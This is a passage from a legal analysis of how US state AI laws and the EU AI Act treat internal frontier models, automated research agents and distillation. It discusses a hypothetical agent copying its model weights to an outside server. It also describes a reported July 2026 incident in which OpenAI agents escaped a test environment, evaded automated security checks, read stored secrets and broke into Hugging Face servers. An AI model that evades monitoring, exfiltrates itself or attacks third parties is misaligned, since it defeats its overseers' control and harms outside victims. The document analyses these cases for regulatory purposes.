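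The table shows when the deployment duties arise. The last column assumes that the developer leaves out the six European companies and excludes the Union market until July.

| Date | Event | State laws | EU, with six European customers in the preview | EU, with the Union excluded from the preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The cloud company receives the weights | Probably deployed in California and Illinois, so transparency reports are due; New York's Act does not yet cover M on these facts | Not on the market | Not on the market |
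| 3 May | 40 companies get access | Deployed under all three laws; any outstanding reports are due, with disclosure statements in New York and Illinois | On the market: documentation, copyright policy and public training summary due; systemic-risk duties apply | Not on the market |
| 1 July | General release | No new report unless the developer has substantially modified M | No second placement; the developer keeps its documents up to date | On the market: the duties in the 3 May row apply |

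In California the report is due on either 1 March or 3 May, depending on whether handing the weights to a host counts as deployment. A developer that publishes in May needs a court to accept that the nine weeks of set-up were only preparation. Publishing in July would be much harder to defend, because 40 companies would already have been using the model in the ordinary way for two months. New York's Act is likely to apply to M from May, when the New York customers start using it, or from March if the cloud company hosts it in the state.

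Excluding the EU from the preview delays market placement by 59 days, which mainly gives the developer more time to finish the European documents. The delay does little to keep M secret, since the American transparency report is already public in May. It also does not postpone notification or the risk assessment during development, because the developer still plans to sell M in the EU.

The exclusion also has to work in practice. Suppose one of the American preview customers builds M into a security product and starts selling it in France on 1 June. Under the Commission's guidelines, M is then on the Union market a month before the planned release. The customer becomes M's provider if the preview contract clearly barred such sales. If the contract only limited the preview to "US companies", the developer is the provider from 1 June, because that limit did not cover what those companies sell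 abroad.

A customer's own staff can create a similar problem. If a New York bank in the preview lets its Paris office log in, the developer can cite a contract term that forbids it. That defence is weaker if the cloud company's logs show regular requests from Paris and the developer leaves the accounts open.

At general release, the developer should make sure that the cloud company's page for M includes the training summary, because the European Commission expects the summary to appear alongside the model on all its public distribution channels. If the developer keeps training M with new data, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. Counted from market placement, the first regular update would be due in early November if the preview included European customers, and at the start of January 2028 if it did not.

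## Automated research agents inside the laboratory

The developer may already be using Model M to develop a successor while the cloud company sets M up for its first customers. An *automated research agent* is an AI system that does AI research or engineering inside a laboratory with limited human direction. It combines a model with tools for running code, reading the company's files and starting experiments. Kwon and Casper listed powers that a laboratory may give such a system but would not give a customer's chatbot, including write access to experimental code and the ability to launch training runs. For research, laboratories also often use "helpful-only" versions of their models, which comply with any request.

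Andrš considered the AI Act's scope especially important for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems create new versions of themselves without human help, because laboratories would often use internal models for this.

### What the laboratories report

Anthropic uses its Claude models to help develop later ones, according to Pistillo. In January 2026 Kwon and Casper quoted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that Claude was "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude". They also cited his statement that AI had generated about 90% of the company's code. Writing code is only part of research, so that figure does not measure Claude's share of the research.

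In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced two internal goals, which Pistillo quotes. The first was an automated "research intern" by September 2026, running on hundreds of thousands of graphics chips, and the second was a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. These targets do not show what OpenAI's agents can do.

Both executives were describing their own companies. Pistillo also cites an outside comparison, *RE-Bench*, in which Wijk and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents against human experts on AI research tasks. They found "a significant gap" between the agents and the best humans in most of the tests. Laboratories have since released more capable models, so the gap may now be smaller.

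The companies' safety frameworks contain their own tests of research automation. According to Pistillo, Google's framework sets a threshold for automating the work of any team of its AI researchers at comparable cost, while the test in Anthropic's 2025 policy was whether a model could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher". Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 could not, but considered it plausible that models with better supporting software were not far from that level. California can penalise a large developer for breaking its framework, so a company's own measure of research automation may have legal force even though no statute sets such a measure. None of these measures affects whether the company has deployed the model.

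### An agent is not a third party

Suppose that in January 2027 the developer runs 5,000 copies of Model M as research agents. They choose experiments, write the training code for Model N, and start its training runs. Ten employees review the results once a day. The developer has not deployed M under any of the three state laws, because no third party has access to it.

Software is not a legal person, and the New York and Illinois definitions of "person" list only human beings and organisations. An automated research agent is the model running with tools, so a developer that starts an agent is using the model and has not made it available to anybody.

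An agent's use of M can only be the developer's, even when nobody watches the agent. A critic could object that an unwatched agent is less under the developer's direction than an embedded contractor, and direction is what makes employees and embedded contractors insiders. But direction matters for them because they are separate people, whose use of M could be their own or the developer's.

The number of agents and the effects of their work matter under the duties on internal use. Running 5,000 agents day and night is surely "extensive" internal use even if only ten employees are involved, so the number of employees would be a poor measure. The definition of catastrophic risk also covers a model that evades its developer's control or carries out cyberattacks with "no meaningful human oversight".

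Automation can also change whether a particular job counts as deployment. On the literal reading of the exception, the developer has probably deployed M if an outside engineering firm uses it to write N's training code, but has not if the developer's own agents do the same job. As laboratories replace outside firms with agents, fewer of their arrangements will require a public report, even if the work becomes riskier. The confidential summaries partly make up for this because they cover internal use, which clearly includes work by the developer's own agents.

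### Agents that work for or with outsiders

The result can change when people outside the company direct the agents. If the developer's staff have the agents redesign a sister company's data centre and then send over the plans, the sister company receives only M's output. But if the sister company's engineers instruct the agents themselves, they are using M, and the developer has probably deployed it, because an affiliate with its own business is probably a third party.

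A contractor who supervises agents as part of the developer's team, under its managers, is probably an insider. An outside firm that runs the agents from its own office is a third party, and the exception covers it only if the agents' main task is to develop or evaluate M itself. The firm is still the one using the agents, even though they do most of the work.

Agents may also contact outsiders. Suppose one finds a bug in an open-source program and sends a fix to the volunteer who maintains it. The volunteer has received M's output. If he replies and the agent discusses only the fix, the developer is still using M for its own work. But if the agent will do whatever he asks, he is arguably using M himself, and a developer that knowingly allows this has made M available to him.

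The hardest case is an agent that copies M's weights to an outside server. Anyone who finds the weights can use M, but the developer neither chose nor permitted the transfer, so a court would probably treat it like a theft. The developer's position is weaker if it had authorised its agents to publish research files and an agent included the weights by mistake, because the agent was then publishing on its behalf. In either case, a developer that finds the copy and leaves it online when it could remove it would struggle to deny that it is making M available.

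### Distillation from an internal model

*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another. The developer might have M answer millions of questions, train a smaller model on the answers, and sell the smaller model. The definition of "deploy" concerns access to the model, and these customers have no access to M, so the developer has not deployed M. This holds even if the smaller model often answers as M would.

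The smaller model needs a transparency report only if it is a frontier model. If its training run takes 8 × 10^25 operations and M used another 3 × 10^25 to write the answers, the total is above the 10^26 threshold, but the training run alone is below it.

California's total includes the "original training run" and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications to "a preceding foundation model". Generating training data is not on that list. If the smaller model starts with new weights, the developer has not modified M, so M's own training does not count either. On this reading, the developer does not have to publish a report on either model.

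The state could reply that the total "shall include" the listed items, which does not exclude others. M's answers exist only to train the smaller model, so the computing used to produce them is arguably part of that model's training. The developer's argument is slightly better because everything on the list is work on the model itself.

The result is clearer if engineers make the smaller model by removing part of M's network and retraining the rest. M is then the preceding foundation model and its 2 × 10^26 operations count towards the total, so the smaller model is a frontier model whatever its size. EU law is also clearer about generated data, because recital 111 of the AI Act includes "synthetic data generation" in the total. Including that data would not change the result in this example, because the smaller model's training run alone is eight times the European threshold.

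Even if the developer must report on the smaller model, the state laws do not expressly require it to disclose that it trained that model on an unreleased model's outputs. The public could therefore use the smaller model for years without learning that M exists. A legislature could change this by requiring developers to name in the report any unreleased model whose outputs they used in training.

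### The same agents under the earlier drafts

SB 1047 and New York's June 2025 text would have covered much of this work. In the table, "covered" means that giving M's agents the task would have triggered the duties required before use or deployment.

| Task for Model M's agents | Enacted state laws | SB 1047 | New York, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix faults in M's own training code | Not deployment | Exempt | Exempt |
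| Test N for dangerous abilities | Not deployment | Covered | Exempt, if N is already a frontier model |
| Write N's training code | Not deployment | Covered | Covered |
| Write answers for N to learn from | Not deployment | Covered | Covered |
| Repair the software behind a customer service | Not deployment | Covered | Covered |

The two drafts differ on testing because New York's also exempted the evaluation of "other frontier models". This would have had an odd result when M's agents grade N's answers, because the legal status of that use would depend on what the grades were for. The use would be exempt as evaluation if engineers relied on the grades to decide whether N is safe, but covered as development if a training program used them to adjust N's weights. A laboratory could easily do both with one set of grades, and the New York text had no word such as "primary" to help classify mixed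 uses.

The developer's best argument under both drafts is that N is only a later version of M, so building N is part of training M. The argument is reasonable if N starts from M's weights, but it fails if the developer trains N from scratch, even if M's agents wrote all the code.

A use-based trigger would therefore have required the developer to assess M and put safeguards in place before its agents started building a new model. The federal bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would probably not do the same. Kwon and Casper read its enforcement provisions as applying only when a company releases a system externally.

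### Research agents in service in the Union

A research agent is an AI system, because it combines a model with other components. If the Dublin staff use M's agents for their work, the developer has probably put the agents into service for its own use in the Union.

The law is less clear if the San Francisco team starts the agents and they run on rented servers in Frankfurt. Article 3(11) does not specify whether use "in the Union" depends on the location of the person, the machine or the results, and Pistillo treats the phrase as unsettled. The location of the people who direct the agents is the best guide, because if the machine's location decided the question, a developer could change the legal result just by moving a job to another data centre. But this test gets harder to apply as people direct the agents less. If Dublin researchers later use the results, Article 2(1)(c) could cover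 the agents anyway.

Applying the rules for AI systems to the agents would require little of the developer, as with a coding assistant, so the main question is whether M itself is on the market. Under the articles alone, it probably is not, but under the Commission's guidelines, the answer may depend on whether the agents' work is "essential" to a product or service for others.

Agents that repair a customer-facing service every night are essential to it if it would soon fail without them. The case is weaker for agents that wrote the service's code. The code may be essential, but under the guidelines the process itself must be essential, and the service can run after the writing has stopped. The case is also weaker for agents that trained a model now on sale. The Commission could argue that the developer would have nothing to sell without the training, while the developer could say that "providing"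 a service means running it. The developer has the better argument on the ordinary meaning of the word, unless its agents keep updating the model after release.

Agents become more essential as employees do less. If agents write a quarter of a service's code, employees could probably take over that work. If no employee understands the code, the service depends on the agents even in the strictest sense. Whether the agents' work supports a product can also change over time. While Model N is only an experiment, their work on it supports no product. Once N goes on sale and the agents maintain it, the Commission could argue that Model M, which runs the agents, is on the market too, although nobody outside the company has used M.

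The developer of a model as large as M may lose this argument even if the agents' work is not essential, because recital 97 can be read as excluding models with systemic risk from the exemption for internal processes.

### The exemption for scientific research

M does not qualify for the alternative exemption in Article 2(6), because the developer built it for many purposes and plans to sell it. That exemption covers only systems and models, "including their output", that are "specifically developed and put into service" solely for scientific research and development.

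A research agent built on M is a closer case. Pistillo points out that Article 2(6) refers to systems *or* models, which could mean that an agent designed only for research is exempt even though the model inside it is not. This could also undermine the integration route for M, because the developer could argue that if the Act does not apply to the agent, putting the agent into service cannot place M on the market. A court might reject that argument, since it would let a developer protect any internal model by giving staff access only through a research tool.

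If M's agents are exempt and they build Model N, the developer might claim that the words "including their output" exempt N too. This argument should fail once the developer sells N or puts it to ordinary use. Recital 12 describes outputs as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and a complete new model is hard to fit into that list. A system that produces commercial models also does not have scientific research as its sole purpose.

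The Act does not define "scientific" research, but recital 25 distinguishes it from "product-oriented research". The recital also provides that any other AI system used for research remains subject to the Act. An agent therefore does not qualify for the exemption just because it does research.

### Pistillo's comparison with chemicals law

Pistillo looks for the distinction in REACH, the EU's 2006 regulation on chemicals, which defines both kinds of research. Scientific research means experimentation, analysis or research "under controlled conditions", with less than one tonne of a substance a year. Guidance from the European Chemicals Agency describes conditions as controlled if measures are in place to minimise or control the exposure of people and the environment. Product-oriented research means scientific development related to making a product or developing a substance further. The guidance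 gives the example of scaling up production in a pilot plant.

Pistillo draws two factors from these definitions, scale and purpose. His examples of scientific AI research include "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to have a fault so that they can study it, and mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a network computes its answers. OpenAI, for instance, trained small models with most of their weights forced to zero, to make their internal workings easier to follow. His examples of product-oriented research include making better use of graphics chips and developing training methods that fix weaknesses in current systems.

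Under this approach, agents that study one small, faulty model in an isolated environment are doing scientific research. The 5,000 agents that build Model N are not, because they work at a large scale to make a product. Agents that test a new learning method on small models are harder to classify, because they work at laboratory scale but the developer may hope to use the method in Model N.

The comparison has several weaknesses, some of which Pistillo raises himself. Scale is a poor test of whether research is scientific. The Large Hadron Collider is an enormous particle accelerator, and the paper announcing its discovery of the Higgs boson had about 3,000 authors, but nobody was developing a product. In chemicals law, a limit of one tonne makes some sense because larger quantities can expose more people. AI research has no obvious equivalent to weight. A limit on computing power would be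 easy to apply, but a small experiment with dangerous data could be riskier than a large one without such data.

REACH also treats product-oriented research more leniently than the comparison suggests, since it can exempt such research from registration for five years if the company notifies the agency. The comparison is therefore weak support for reading the AI Act as exempting one kind of research and fully regulating the other.

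Purpose is the better factor, but it can be hard to establish. Pistillo gives the example of an AI system that discovers a new way of learning, which the developer then uses as the basis for its next models. The work may have been scientific when the system did it and commercially useful a month later. A laboratory that sells models can find a product use for most of what it learns about them, so almost none of its research would count as scientific under a strict purpose test.

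Data protection law supports a broader reading. Under Recital 159 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), scientific research should be interpreted broadly, to include "technological development and demonstration", applied research and privately funded research, with no limit on scale. On that reading, even the agents building N could be doing scientific research.

However, the GDPR still applies to research, relaxing some rules and requiring safeguards in return. Article 2(6) takes a system outside the AI Act completely, which is a good reason to read it more narrowly. The broad reading also conflicts with recital 25, because much product-oriented research is applied, privately funded technological development. The GDPR is useful mainly as evidence that a private company can do scientific research, and that the work need not be small.

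Article 2(6) therefore probably does not exempt agents used to build commercial models. It could exempt a system built only to study how networks work, as long as nobody also uses it to improve a product.

### Work before placement or service

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development "regarding" systems or models before they are placed on the market or put into service. Pistillo distinguishes this work *on* a system or model from research that a system carries out, which is the subject of Article 2(6).

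When M's agents build N, Article 2(8) can exempt the development of N without exempting the agents. Recital 25 confirms that the exemption covers product-oriented work, so the research does not have to be scientific. But the agents are already in service if the developer uses them for routine research in the Union.

The date an agent enters service may be hard to determine. If engineers give an agent practice problems with known answers, they are still testing it. When the agent takes over experiments the company needs, it has probably entered service. Between these two stages, a laboratory might test the agent on real experiments and keep the useful results. The developer has a stronger claim to the exemption while engineers check every result and would have done the work anyway.

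Continuous retraining makes the exemption harder to apply. Suppose version 3 of M runs the agents that train version 4, which then replaces it. The Commission treats later versions by the same developer as the same model. If the use of version 3 already counts as placing M on the market, for instance through the integration route, then version 4 is trained after placement, and the developer would have to treat each new version as part of a model already under the Act.

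### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

The Hugging Face attack is the best real test of how these laws treat an internal model, although it began in cybersecurity evaluations rather than in research by automated agents. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, much of it within 13 hours. Inside OpenAI, the agents read 956 stored secrets.

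The two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model of similar scale, which had the broader confirmed role. In its report, as quoted by CyberScoop, OpenAI describes the research model as "not intended for public use" and used only by "a small number of OpenAI personnel for internal research". OpenAI (2026) wrote in an update of 28 July that it had deactivated and encrypted the model.

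Assuming the internal model was above the compute threshold, OpenAI had not deployed it under California law because only the company's own personnel used it. The number of agents and their autonomy do not matter. Hugging Face suffered the effects of the model but never received access to it. The New York and Illinois laws had not taken effect, but their definitions would give the same result.

**California's incident rules** were the most obvious rules that could apply without deployment. Nobody has reported deaths, injuries or damage near $1 billion, so the remaining ground is the one covering models that deceive their developer. The Next Web reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found that the agents had evaded automated security checks at both companies. This evasion could count as a deceptive technique for subverting OpenAI's controls.

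The law excludes behaviour that an evaluation was designed to elicit, but the exclusion probably does not help OpenAI, because OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills, not whether they would evade its own monitoring. It is harder to say whether the behaviour showed "materially increased catastrophic risk". A state prosecutor could argue that it did, because the agents worked together to break into a company. OpenAI could answer that the agents were trying to cheat on a test, which falls far short of the scale of harm that the definition of catastrophic risk requires.

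OpenAI's framework could also create liability. OpenAI noticed in late May that models were reaching the internet from their test environment. After a second alert on 27 June, on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. If OpenAI had committed in its framework to stopping an evaluation in those circumstances, the decision could be a violation, whether or not the later attack was reportable.

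SB 1047 would have exempted the evaluation only if it was "reasonable". OpenAI could have argued that it was at first, but much less easily after the two warnings. The bill could also have applied earlier, to the internal research, if staff used the model to study cooperation between agents in general, because that purpose was not exclusively related to training or evaluating this model. The New York text did not require an evaluation to be reasonable, so OpenAI would have had a better defence there for the evaluation, though not necessarily for the research.

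The Next Web argued that the EU duty to report serious incidents might not apply to the internal model, because OpenAI had never placed it on the market. Going by the articles alone, that is correct. The integration route would require use in the EU, and OpenAI has not disclosed where the personnel worked. Even if they had used the model in Dublin, OpenAI could have relied on Article 2(8) for the evaluation. Its claim under Article 2(6) would be weak, because it had trained the model to be more persistent and better at working with other agents, and both are useful in a product. Under Pistillo's comparison with chemicals law, the escape is also evidence that the conditions were not controlled.

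OpenAI might still have owed a report because of GPT-5.6 Sol. If that model was already on the EU market, Article 55 applied to it, and a developer should not escape the duty just because a second model did most of the damage. Establishing the duty would still mean showing that the event was a serious incident and that GPT-5.6 Sol contributed to it. The Act's definition includes serious harm to property and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, so much would depend on whether the agents reached personal data. Kwon and Casper also note that incident reporting under the Code of Practice applies across a model's lifecycle, although the Code cannot bring an internal model under the Act.

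### What officials and lawmakers have said

Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state considered the attack below SB 53's reporting threshold. This appears to be the only official view on whether one of these laws covered the attack. It does not settle whether internal agents can trigger deployment, because it concerns the reporting threshold rather than the meaning of "deploy".

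The European Commission has not published a comparable view. Its AI Office sent its first formal information requests in August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, while Mätzler gives it as 24 August. One set of requests concerned safety, outside evaluations and monitoring models once they are on the market. The Commission has not named the recipients. It can send such requests to the provider of a general-purpose model to check compliance with Articles 53 and 55. OpenAI is the provider of its released models, but it could argue that this does not oblige it to answer questions about a model it never released.

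Other American officials have relied on general investigative powers, which do not depend on whether OpenAI deployed anything. The Next Web reported in August that Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena, weeks after 15 states told the company to preserve its documents.

The sponsors of the three state laws, Scott Wiener, Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, responded by asking the leading laboratories to negotiate a pact on the pace of development, which third parties would verify, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). The lawmakers said the pact would add to government action, not replace it. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues wrote in November that California would need to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and to respond to the possibility that AI fully automates AI research.

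More specifically, OpenAI wants SB 53 to require monitoring of frontier models "under training or evaluation" for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This duty would have applied to the model that attacked Hugging Face, even without proof of deployment, injury or a billion dollars in damage. It might not apply to M's research agents, because M is arguably under neither training nor evaluation once they do routine work on Model N. California could cover them by adding "or internal use" to OpenAI's wording. It would also need to define "third party", because the term means a model's victim in OpenAI's proposal but a model's recipient in the definition of "deploy".
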